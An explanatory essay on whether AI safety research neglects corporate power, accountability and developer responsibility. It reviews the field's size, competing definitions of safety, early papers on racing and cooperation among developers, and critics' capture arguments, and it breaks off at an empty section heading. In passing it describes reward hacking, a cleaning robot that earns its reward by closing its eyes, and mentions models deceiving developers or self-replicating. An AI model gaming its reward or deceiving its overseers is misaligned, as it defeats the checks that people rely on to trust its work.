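# Does AI safety research neglect corporate power and the responsibility of developers?

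## What the charge says and what would count as neglect

AI safety is the research field and community that tries to prevent accidents, misuse and catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many of its members joined out of concern about existential risk, which means human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Much of their work is alignment, the technical task of making a model pursue the goals its designers or users intend. A neighbouring community, AI ethics, studies fairness, accountability and the present harms of AI systems and of the institutions that deploy them. The two communities often attribute the same failure to different causes. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe safety researchers as blaming a badly specified objective and ethics researchers as blaming a social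 system that reproduces old inequities at scale.

Both communities depend on a small number of firms for the systems they study. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a set of databases on the industry, attributes the most powerful systems to "a handful of companies and research labs". The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are usually called frontier developers.

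Critics charge that AI safety researchers study how models might go wrong but not the power of the companies that build them or those companies' responsibility for harm. Safety researchers reply that they aim much of their work at those companies, that the technical problems would remain whoever owned the models, and that other people study corporate power. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because the two sides use "neglect" and "safety" in different senses.

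### How large the field is

AI safety is a small field, so it leaves many things out. The best-known estimates of its size come from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity with roots in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good with given resources and has funded much AI safety work. Its *AI safety fieldbuilding* estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand by 2025. In February 2026, its *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* gave a figure of "only a few thousand people" working on the most important challenges from AI, a looser category.

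Non-technical AI safety work, where most work on companies would sit, seems to have grown faster than technical work since 2023. In January 2023, *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* put the total at about 400, with a plausible range of 200 to 1,000, and three quarters of them in technical research. In September 2025, known safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time posts, roughly 600 of them technical and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The two counts may not be comparable, because the 2025 total includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which many people would class as AI ethics, and leaves out university researchers who do safety work without belonging to a safety organisation.

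Few people inside the companies work on safety, either. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and called the investment in safety roles a "rounding error" compared with the money going into more powerful systems.

### Power, accountability and responsibility

Corporate power, in this dispute, is a company's ability to shape markets, law, public knowledge or research agendas in its own favour. Market power is the most familiar kind. A hospital that wants one of the strongest models, for example, must accept the terms of one of a handful of sellers. Power over law is less visible. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, points out that developers write the risk thresholds for their own models and that California then requires them to publish those documents and comply with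 them, so a company's own text becomes part of the standard that binds it. The standard example of power over public knowledge is the tobacco industry. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, describes how tobacco companies learned from internal research that cigarettes cause cancer and then paid for decades of denial. On research agendas, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes Dai's complaint that, given the financial incentives, alignment work "often turns into product development in disguise". The complaint is plausible because making a model better at following instructions also makes it easier to sell.

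A developer is accountable when it must explain its conduct to someone who can impose consequences. A company that publishes a long safety report has explained itself, but nobody has held it to account if no reader can fine it, sue it or stop the release. Meta's framework, as Singhal notes, commits the company to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Meta decides what is acceptable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* contrasts such self-policing with aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power, where liability rules and regulators make safety failures extremely expensive.

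Responsibility is a wider notion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) divides it into three parts: who can act on a risk, who ought to act, and whose failure to act lets the harm happen. These may be different parties. If a model gives dangerous medical advice, the clinic that deployed it may have a clear duty to its patients but no way to retrain the model, while the developer can retrain it. A regulator may have the duty to intervene but lack the information it would need. Developer responsibility is the developer's share of this responsibility, both the duty to prevent harm from its models and the duty to answer for harm that occurs.

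That share is hard to work out because when many contributors produce an outcome, it is difficult to tell who is responsible for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified this difficulty in 1996 and called it the problem of many hands. Singhal argues that a trained model makes the problem worse. The people who wrote its training data, ranked its answers, drafted its guiding principles and set its test thresholds all shaped it, but outsiders can see only the model.

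### Three versions of the charge

On the plainest reading, the charge is that too little safety work studies companies. This is neglect of attention, and one can test for it by counting how many of the field's papers, jobs, grants and campaigns concern what developers do rather than what their models do. Low numbers on all of these would support the charge, and a substantial body of work on company conduct would refute it.

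Papers alone are a poor sample of the field's work. A count might compare pre-deployment research (on models in the laboratory before release) with post-deployment research (on their effects in use), but a study of how a chatbot affects its users can leave out the company. Such a count also misses political work. The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Pause AI, which all campaign on AI risk, endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO's technology institute. Some of the field's written work also deals with companies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* treats corporate indifference, where a firm goes ahead with a product it knows to be harmful, as a source of AI risk in its own right, and recommends regulation and liability. That counts against the charge, though it is only a passage in a survey, not a research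 programme.

A fair test also requires critics to say beforehand what would prove them wrong. In *Whose Safety?*, Oduro (2026) did this on a different subject, predicting that research on anti-Black harm would stay out of the venues where safety researchers publish. The prediction would fail if race-focused papers rose alongside safety papers at the main machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Critics of the field's record on companies could likewise name the share of papers or posts that would be enough to refute the charge of neglect.

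Neglect by framing is a different complaint, that safety researchers may write a great deal about harm yet place its cause in the model rather than in the company's choices. Singhal's November 2026 paper, the newest statement of this complaint, argues that developers' published frameworks, and the laws that build on them, treat the model as the only cause of its failures. OpenAI's framework covers a model that can replicate itself whether or not someone has told it to, so its definition leaves out the person who gave the order. California's statute counts certain deceptions of a developer by its model as critical safety incidents, except when a tester set out to provoke them, but does not mention anyone else who prompted or configured the model. On Singhal's reading, talk of a model "going rogue" therefore hides a failure of foresight by the people who set the limits it crossed. *Unsafe at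 any AUC* (2026) makes a similar complaint about research. It argues that most safety work tries to build a more reliable component, while safety also depends on the people, organisations and incentives around that component.

Readers can test the charge against the explanations and remedies that safety researchers offer. The charge holds if researchers attribute a harm only to the model even when a rushed release or limited testing contributed to it, but not if they also name the company's decision and propose a consequence for it.

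Singhal's evidence only partly meets this test. It comes mainly from company frameworks and statutes rather than the research literature, and Singhal grants that these documents also place duties on developers. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including their sources. Studying a technical failure also does not excuse the company responsible for it, just as a metallurgist who studies fatigue cracks in aircraft wings does not excuse an airline that skipped the inspections.

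The last version is neglect through dependence, in which money, jobs and access keep safety researchers from criticising companies. It is a special case of capture, where an industry comes to steer the research or regulation meant to check it. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, describe this happening to whole companies. In their account, the founders of OpenAI, and later of Anthropic, feared what unrestrained corporate AI would do, and then the same market incentives co-opted both firms.

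Good evidence for the charge against individual researchers would be a documented case in which a company withdrew funds or access after criticism, or a comparison showing that researchers with company money criticise companies less than similar researchers without it. Evidence against the charge would be funded researchers who publish damaging results and keep their funding, or independent researchers who ignore companies just as much. This version of the charge is probably the hardest to establish, because fear and lack of interest produce the same silence, and because people who already think well of a company are more likely to apply for a job there.

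Showing who benefits does not settle the question either. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* cites Gebru and Torres for the view that portraying misaligned AI as a danger to human survival helps developers evade accountability. Perhaps it does, but researchers can sincerely hold a belief that happens to suit a company, and the belief can be true.

Each of the three versions can be true or false independently of the others. A company's policy team could publish many papers on liability law and correctly trace harms to corporate decisions, yet never mention its employer. A further complaint, the distraction claim, is that talk of existential risk draws concern and resources away from present harms and company conduct. It often accompanies the other three, and Roytburg and Miller treat it as one of two tensions that keep the safety and ethics communities apart. The distraction claim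 concerns the field's effect on everyone else, so the evidence for it would have to come from outside the field, from budgets, news coverage and how legislators spend their time.

### Why a small share is not yet neglect

If a careful count found that three safety papers in a hundred dealt with company conduct, that alone would not show neglect, because the word implies that the number ought to be higher. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* applies a more useful standard than share of publications by comparing the resources a problem receives with its size. Factory farming looks neglected on that standard because it affects around a trillion animals a year and attracts a tiny fraction of the money that goes to global health. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which tries to measure the safety share of companies' research, opens with a similar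 caution, describing its measurement as accurate but only doubtfully connected to the quantity that matters.

One innocent explanation for a low share is that other people do the work. Lawyers, economists and journalists study companies, and Roytburg and Miller describe accountability research within AI ethics as an attempt to work out where legal and institutional responsibility for AI harms should lie. This division of labour is sensible as long as the findings reach people outside the field that produced them. They may not, since Roytburg and Miller also found that more than 80 per cent of collaborations stay within either the safety or the ethics community. If governments then turn mainly to safety researchers for advice about AI, they may never hear what the others have learned about companies.

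Tractability is another possible reason to work on something else. In what Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, engineers object to AI ethics because calls for justice or inclusivity are hard to turn into changes in a model's architecture or training. That is a fair reason for a machine-learning researcher to choose a different topic, but a weak one for the whole field, because the tools for changing a company's conduct are statutes, contracts and lawsuits, and about half of the people at safety organisations already work on policy, governance or advocacy.

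Company conduct may also matter less than the technical problems. People disagree about this, and counting papers cannot settle it. Someone who thinks that nobody yet knows how to align a very capable model will expect disaster whoever owns it, and will regard corporate reform as secondary. Someone who thinks that workable safeguards exist, or soon will, and that firms skip them under competitive pressure will put corporate reform first. Both could be right about different risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* leans towards the second view when it warns that, without outside pressure, companies will keep putting short-term competitive advantage ahead of safety.

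### Where the field ends

All of this assumes that one can tell safety papers from other papers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, show how much depends on that distinction and set out three definitions of the field. Under the Safety Conception, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. The Catastrophic Conception restricts the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophic harms from future systems. The Engineering Conception includes work to the extent that it applies the methods of safety engineering, such as hazard identification and risk analysis. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that many safety researchers would endorse the first definition if asked, but in practice sort research by one of the other two.

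The strength of the charge of neglect depends on how AI safety is defined. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list "private concentration of power and resources" among the topics that clearly belong to the field on the Safety Conception but that its members often treat as marginal. On that definition, a study of why a company released a model that had failed its tests is safety research, and a shortage of such studies is a gap in the field. On the Catastrophic Conception, a safety researcher can answer that market prices and the pay of data workers are outside the field, so their absence follows from the definition and doesn't reveal bias. But even this narrower definition includes a race between developers that ends in the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, as well as anything that would slow that race.

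The Engineering Conception gives stranger results. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that it would exclude proposals to license the largest models, even though safety researchers wrote some of them. But a focus on engineering need not exclude companies, because safety engineers in other industries study organisations too. *Unsafe at any AUC* draws on aviation, nuclear power and finance to do this.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the broad definition for two reasons. First, it explains what unites the field's standard topics, many of which, such as interpreting a model's inner workings, concern present systems as much as future ones. Second, it should reduce more harm, because funders would judge every project on its merits instead of automatically favouring one class of harm. In reply to the worry that work on catastrophe would lose out, they say it would keep its priority wherever its merits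 justified it. The second reason assumes that funders can compare a biased hiring tool with a small chance of extinction on one scale. If funders can't, specialists have a better case for a narrow field than Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow.

Still, "that is not our field" is not a neutral defence, because the borders between disciplines affect who gets funding and whom governments treat as experts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn that confining the definition of AI safety to future catastrophe lets developers talk about safety while resisting effective regulation, a practice known as safety-washing.

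Even their broad definition leaves out part of what the critics want. They write that questions about power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction, and that proposals for accountability aim mainly at justice for people whom AI systems have already harmed. A company might decide alone how its assistant answers political questions for hundreds of millions of users. Even if it decided well and harmed nobody, one could still ask what gave it the right to decide, but under the Safety Conception that question belongs to another field.

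## AI companies in early safety research, 2013 to 2020

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) did more than any other technical agenda to define AI safety. It sets out five ways a machine-learning system can cause unintended harm. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls it a "landmark paper", and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses it to explain the subject. The paper discusses the designer of a system but not the company developing it. At around the same time, a smaller group of researchers, most of them interested in policy, wrote about developers as organisations that compete, cut corners and might agree to make promises.

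### The designer and the cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". Their running example is an office-cleaning robot whose designer always means well. Things go wrong because the designer lacks control over some part of how the robot learns or what it encounters.

In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the designer of a cleaning robot controls its objective function, the formula that scores its behaviour. The designer wants a clean office with everything else left as it was, but no formula can list every object the robot might knock over. To limit such side effects, the paper suggests a general penalty for changing the surroundings, measured against what would have happened if the robot had stood still. Reward hacking is a second problem with the formula. The designer wants the messes gone but can reward only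 what the robot's sensors register, so a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can earn the reward by closing its eyes. To counter this, the designer can combine several rewards, or plant a loophole as a trip wire that raises an alarm when the robot uses it.

In scalable oversight, the designer knows what a good result is (a user who inspected the office for hours would be happy with it) but can check for it only occasionally. The designer controls how to use those few checks and which easily measured substitutes, such as visible dirt, the robot learns from in between. In safe exploration, the designer wants the robot to try new ways of mopping without ever putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet, and can confine the experiments to a simulator or to places where mistakes do little damage. The last problem, distributional shift, is a difference between the conditions of training and those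 of use. The designer wants a robot that works in new places, or at least notices when it can't handle them. The designer controls the training data and the model but not what the robot will meet, and harsh methods that worked on a factory floor could do a lot of harm in an office.

In a real company, other people would make many of the decisions this designer takes as given. A manager would set the oversight budget, a launch date would limit the time for practice in a simulator, and somebody would decide to sell a factory robot to an office. Amodei and colleagues leave those choices out. Even their most commercial example, an advertising system that makes popular advertisements more popular by printing them in larger type, omits them and gives the cost as "a temporary loss of revenue".

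"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" twice raises the possibility of attributing harm to the people who built the system. It notes that side effects could be treated as "the responsibility of each individual designer", and bad reward functions as individual incompetence. The paper looks for general causes instead, because a remedy for one might work across many systems. That is a sensible research strategy, and the paper adds that remedies for side effects would not replace extensive testing. But it lists faults in learning systems without identifying who should answer for them. The paper strongly supports work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, and lists several such topics as related research near the end, but that list does not include the conduct or legal liability of developers.

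Four of the six authors worked for organisations that build AI. Amodei, Olah and Dan Mané were at Google Brain, a Google research group, and John Schulman was at OpenAI. Amodei and Olah later helped found Anthropic. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford. Paul Christiano was at Berkeley, with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, and did a small part of his work as a contractor, some of it at OpenAI. The authors thank Google Brain for encouraging them to publish. Their employers may have influenced where they drew the boundary, but so may their training as machine-learning researchers.

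*AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021), a history of three AI subfields, judged that AI safety's inquiry into society "remains limited to catastrophic risk evaluation". But it credited the field with thinking on an unusually long and wide scale, and gave the field's work on AI arms races as an example.

### A race between developers

The best-known work of that kind is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models mathematically a race to create the first very powerful AI. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford published it. Shulman contributed while he was a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit safety group, according to MIRI's *New Paper*.

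In the model, each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a number *μ*. Each team then picks a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skill decides the race when *μ* is large, but a team can win by being reckless when *μ* is small.

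Suppose there are two teams, *μ* and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. Both start at a safety level of 0.8. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51 per cent. Winning is worth 0.8 more than losing, because the AI has an 80 per cent chance of working, so the better chance of winning raises the team's expected payoff by 0.008. The lower safety reduces it by only 0.005, because the team wins about half the time and each win is now 0.01 riskier. The team therefore lowers its safety, and its rival does the same. They stop at 0.5, where the gain no longer exceeds the loss. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can gain by changing its choice alone, and it carries a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Each team's expected payoff is now 0.25, half of what it would be if both chose full safety.

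With *n* teams, a team that slightly reduces its safety gains *se*/*μ* for each unit of safety it gives up and loses 1/*n*. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if that fraction is larger than 1. Danger therefore increases with the number of teams and the enmity between them.

The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, strong teams can be cautious while weak ones take more risk, and the equilibrium safety level is *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1. If every team knows the others' capabilities too, only the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ, matters. To overtake, the runner-up must go Δ below the leader's safety level, *s*. Winning is then worth *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). These are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, which is the highest safety level the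 leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. A leader who is barely ahead can therefore take almost no precautions.

With *μ* = 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
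| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, which surprised the authors. Adding teams raises the risk throughout the table. But it can lower the risk when skill matters far more than recklessness and teams know only their own capability, because a larger field makes a strong and therefore cautious team more likely to win. At *μ* = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 4.0 per cent with five teams and 4.7 per cent with two.

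Armstrong and colleagues want developers to build trust, share discoveries, merge, and agree on limits. Their model has no customers, courts or regulators, so nobody in it could enforce any of this. It also assumes that a team which causes a disaster loses everything it cares about. A company would take even fewer precautions than the model predicts if most of the damage fell on other people.

### Why companies underinvest in safety

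*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) brings customers, courts and regulators back into the discussion. Its three authors listed their affiliation as OpenAI, which had received some of its early money from philanthropists worried about AI risk. The paper argues that drug companies also profit from being early, but that regulation, lawsuits and lost sales keep them from racing to the bottom on safety.

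These pressures are weaker for AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and often neither can its developer or the regulator. Much of the harm falls on third parties. For example, a biased tool for pre-trial risk assessment hurts defendants, not the authority that bought it. Lawsuits work badly when harm is spread thinly over many people, or when it is so large that the company could never pay. Regulators may lack the technical knowledge they need, and firms can move abroad. If companies are also racing, when one firm cuts safety, the others have a reason to do the same, and all may end up with less safety than they wanted.

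Askell and colleagues treat competition between AI companies as a game in which a company either cooperates, by keeping up an acceptable level of safety work, or defects. Its payoff is *a* if both it and its rival cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone, and *d* if both defect. If it believes its rival will cooperate with probability *p*, it should cooperate when *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. For example, if *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 and *d* = 1, defecting earns 1 more whatever the rival does. A fine of 2 for unsafe development lowers *c* to 2 and *d* to −1, so cooperating earns 1 more whatever the rival does. More trust between companies raises *p*, but this helps only if a company gains more by cooperating with a cooperative rival than by defecting against it.

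"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" recommends four things: correcting mistaken beliefs about rivals, joint research on safety, more openness to outside scrutiny, and rewards or penalties for meeting high standards. Only the penalties could force an unwilling company to comply. The paper's own evidence suggests that this matters, because the American chemical industry's voluntary safety programme, Responsible Care, has a weaker reputation than its counterpart in nuclear power, perhaps because the nuclear body has an agreement with a regulator that can impose sanctions. Yet the paper also cites, as a step against racing, OpenAI's 2018 pledge to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level general AI first, without naming anyone who could hold OpenAI to it.

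They analyse companies as pure profit-seekers but say they do not believe this description, and warn that treating companies this way can make it true. Critics may see this as employees being kind to their employer. But if even a well-meaning company cuts back on safety under pressure, good intentions cannot replace outside constraint, which strengthens the case for regulation.

### Sharing profits and proving claims

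*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), written at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, made a more definite request. It asked companies to promise, before anyone knows which of them will make extreme profits, to give away part of those profits. The rate depends on a company's profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A signatory owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of that total, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent, 20 per cent on profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on anything above.

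In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes about $24 billion on earnings between $268 billion and $2.68 trillion, and $464 billion on earnings above that, for a total of about $488 billion. A company that earned $268 billion that year would owe nothing.

Lawyers worry that a windfall clause would conflict with directors' duty to act in the company's interest. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that American courts judge such decisions by what managers could expect at the time, and that a small chance of an enormous bill has a modest expected cost. They compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook issued to Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay then and later brought him over $5.3 billion. A signed clause could probably bind a company, but no company has to sign, and they worry about loopholes, creative accounting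 and outright refusal to pay. They concede that taxes might be better, but a clause needs only the consent of individual firms and can send money across borders. *Democratising AI* (2023) also presents it as a middle way in case taxation proves insufficient. Under both accounts, the company shares its money but still decides what to build and when to release it.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) addressed those decisions more directly. More than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but these were not binding, and outsiders could not tell whether a developer followed them and could do little if it didn't. Brundage and colleagues therefore wanted developers to make claims that evidence could refute, for example about the level of privacy protection a system guarantees.

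The report's ten recommendations include outside audits, payments to people who find bias or safety flaws, shared records of incidents, and public funding for computing power so that academics can check industry's claims. The funding proposal addresses a form of corporate power, since a company's claims are hard to challenge when only its rivals can afford to repeat its experiments. The report also says that it is "people who are ultimately responsible for AI development", rather than machines.

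"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (Brundage et al., 2020) is weakest on enforcement. Its formal recommendation on auditing is only that a task force should study how to conduct and fund it. Brundage and colleagues describe four possible kinds of auditor, including an independent body with government power to punish, but do not choose between them. They do insist that private audits should complement regulation, not replace it. Ten of the 59 authors listed an OpenAI affiliation, and five listed a Google one.

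Their wish for openness need not conflict with the racing model, in which the dangerous knowledge is about capability, because an audit would mainly reveal precautions. However, an auditor who looks closely at a developer's precautions will usually learn about its capability too.

### What the field said it was leaving out

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, two university researchers, Critch and Krueger (2020), reviewed 29 research directions that might lower the risk of human extinction. They knew of no technical agenda that discussed existential risk explicitly and at length, so these agendas neglected at least one large subject besides companies.

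Critch and Krueger also observed that most technical research on catastrophic risk had studied one human giving instructions to one AI system. In their terminology, a well-organised institution can count as the one human. A company is then treated as a single person with a single set of wishes, which leaves out any conflict between its shareholders, managers and worried engineers. Critch and Krueger doubted that this arrangement would last, because other people would demand a share in controlling a powerful system and competitors would copy it.

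Companies have a larger place in Critch and Krueger's list of dangers, which includes unsafe races between developers, and the release of a lethal system because its developer is indifferent to the consequences. One of their 29 research directions is to work out how much computing power, data or other capacity a developer could have before it must register and accept audits, much as some American farm rules apply only to farms above a certain size. A government could enforce such a threshold, though they expected companies to settle just below it. They proposed the threshold as a subject for research and left each jurisdiction to balance regulation and innovation.

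They set aside social and safety problems short of extinction, and said the omission was "in no way intended as an appraisal of their importance". They also warned that institutions that collaborate too closely may collude and gain too much power over everyone else. This is a real objection to the racing model's advice that teams merge, because a merger that reduces racing can also create a monopoly.

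### Which version of the charge fits

The charge that safety research neglects corporate power through its framing fits "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) well. The paper attributes accidents to poor design, but nearly all its remedies are changes to the learning system, and it never mentions the employer who sets the designer's budget and deadline. The charge does not fit "Racing to the Precipice" (2013) or "The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" (2019), which trace danger to what developers choose under competition. A critic could fairly attack their shared assumption that developers would prefer to be safe and that the race prevents them. None of the three papers bases its case on the misconduct of a particular AI company.

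Safety researchers had modelled developers' incentives by 2013, three years before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used a cleaning robot as its main example, so it is harder to say without qualification that the field paid developers too little attention. However, a handful of papers cannot show how common such work was, and the technical agendas gave newcomers little reason to look for it.

The papers do not support the suspicion that researchers neglected corporate power and responsibility because they depended on AI companies, although the researchers' affiliations make it a reasonable one. OpenAI staff wrote the most detailed explanation of why AI companies underinvest in safety. Their employment could still have discouraged harsher proposals, but Armstrong and colleagues and Critch and Krueger, who worked at institutes and universities, asked no more of companies than they did. Fines,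 compulsory registration and auditors with the power to punish all appear in this literature, mostly as options left for others to work out.

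## The critics' case, from research capture to longtermism

Before the dispute over AI safety began, critics suspected that money was shaping research on AI ethics. Critics later raised the same suspicion about safety researchers, and added arguments about the safety field's beliefs and about who gets to decide what "safe" means.

### The comparison with tobacco

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. In 1954, as evidence linking smoking to lung cancer reached the public, tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with public-health researchers. They also set up a research council, which by 1986 boasted of over $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of this science was sound, but most of the money went to subjects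 other than the health effects of tobacco. Industry lawyers often chose the projects, rejecting proposals that accepted nicotine as addictive and funding research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

Abdalla and Abdalla think technology companies may be affecting research in a similar way. They argue that industry money biases research even when nobody intends it to, because academics need grants and learn what a funder likes, and that technology companies pay many of the academics who study AI's effects on society. They conclude that company money influences what these academics work on, and that anyone who claims to study those effects should be financially independent. They do not accuse the companies of plotting. Only lawsuits revealed what the tobacco companies had intended, and no lawsuit had revealed the intentions of technology companies.

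To test the second premise, they looked up 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. They could establish the funding of 149, of whom 77 (52 per cent) had at some point received a grant or award directly from a large technology company. Among professors who had published at least one paper on AI ethics or fairness since 2015, the figure was 19 out of 33 (58 per cent). When they also counted student funding and past jobs, including internships, it rose to 32 out of 33.

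Abdalla and Abdalla also counted professors who work on AI of any kind, and 48 out of 83 of them had received company money. That is 58 per cent, the same share as among ethics professors. The companies therefore seem to have been funding AI research in general, including the work of ethicists in computer science departments, rather than singling out ethicists. Another 16 ethics professors had published too little about their funding to classify, so the true share among ethics professors could be anywhere from 39 to 71 per cent. Abdalla and Abdalla also acknowledge that the four elite universities they studied can't represent all of academia.

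The first premise matters more, and most of Abdalla and Abdalla's evidence for it comes from medicine. Within AI, they point to leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone", but those scientists were employees, not professors with grants. They did not compare what professors with and without company money had written about the companies, although they could have started with their own data. They therefore establish a risk that dependence on company money leads to neglect, but they don't show that it has. They also studied people who worked on AI ethics, not AI safety, so if company money makes researchers timid, it should make the critics timid too.

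### Dependence on data and computing power

Companies can withhold data and computing power as well as grants. Whittaker (2021), in *The Steep Cost of Capture*, argues that the celebrated advances in AI of the previous decade came from concentrated data and computing power, not from fundamental breakthroughs in technique. A few large companies own those resources, so anyone who wants to study modern AI depends on those companies, which can influence what universities study and what the public learns about the AI business. Whittaker compares them to the American military during the Cold War, which shaped academic research and punished dissenters.

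She probably understates the role of new techniques, but her argument needs only the weaker claim that good ideas are not enough without a great deal of hardware, which is hard to dispute. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* notes that less than a decade ago anyone with a handful of graphics processors could train a language model, so academics could afford to do the work.

Whittaker's argument explains a shortage of independent research on models better than a shortage of research on companies. Researchers who want to see how a frontier developer trains its models must work there or get permission. Studying the same developer's lobbying, contracts or release decisions takes documents and people willing to talk, but hardly any computing power. Companies can refuse interviews, but people who study the oil industry have the same difficulty.

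Whittaker also argues that companies capture their critics. In passages that the sociologist Antonio Casilli shared on a mailing list, she writes that they fund and promote the weakest ones, often AI ethics institutions that take the industry's present form as given. She adds that companies favour technical remedies for bias, which present discrimination as "a problem of bad code". Her 2021 argument is an early statement of neglect by framing, aimed at AI ethics at the time.

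This part of the argument is difficult to disprove because it counts refusing to fund a critic as silencing and funding one as co-optation, so either choice confirms the theory. A fair test would first rank critics by how severe their criticism is, then check which ones the companies paid. *Capital and CHI* (2025), which extends the idea of capture to research on how people use computers, is also mainly theoretical.

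### Who decides what is safe

By 2023 AI safety had become prominent enough to attract the same kind of criticism. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a one-page article in *Science*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) noted that large companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that deal with harm from current systems. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the most general models. Lazar, a philosopher, and Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, thought AI safety's prevailing technical agenda was inadequate for the questions it would soon have to address. They called for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a model together with the people and institutions around it.

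The case for this starts from the fact that safety is partly a matter of values, because somebody has to decide which harms count and how much of each is tolerable before anyone can call a system safe. An engineer can measure whether a model meets that standard, but that doesn't establish who had the right to set it. If alignment succeeded completely, a model would do exactly what its developer wanted. The developer would then have more power over everyone the model affects, and improving the model further would not settle whether the developer ought to have that power. At a workshop described in a report by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024), Lazar said that the best hope of setting goals such as safety was to combine technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power relations.

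Lazar and Nelson's argument supports the claim that the way AI safety research frames problems neglects corporate power and developers' responsibility. It also raises the question of legitimacy, which even Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of AI safety leaves out. It is much weaker evidence that the field pays these subjects too little attention, because Lazar and Nelson describe a technical agenda and do not count what the field publishes. Their description fits work in the tradition of the cleaning robot, but not the papers on racing and underinvestment that other safety researchers had been writing since 2013.

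Some safety researchers agree with the critics. Andrew Critch, in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, says that technical researchers would love to find a field so certain to help that they need not think about corporate ethics or geopolitics, and that "no such field exists". David Krueger, his co-author on the 2020 survey of existential safety, also co-wrote *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025), which builds on Lazar and Nelson's article and proposes research on AI systems as parts of larger social systems. An agenda only lists work to do, but this one makes it harder to claim that the complaint comes only from outsiders and that safety researchers ignore it. Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) also cites Lazar and Nelson's article in its advice to policymakers.

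### The beliefs behind artificial general intelligence

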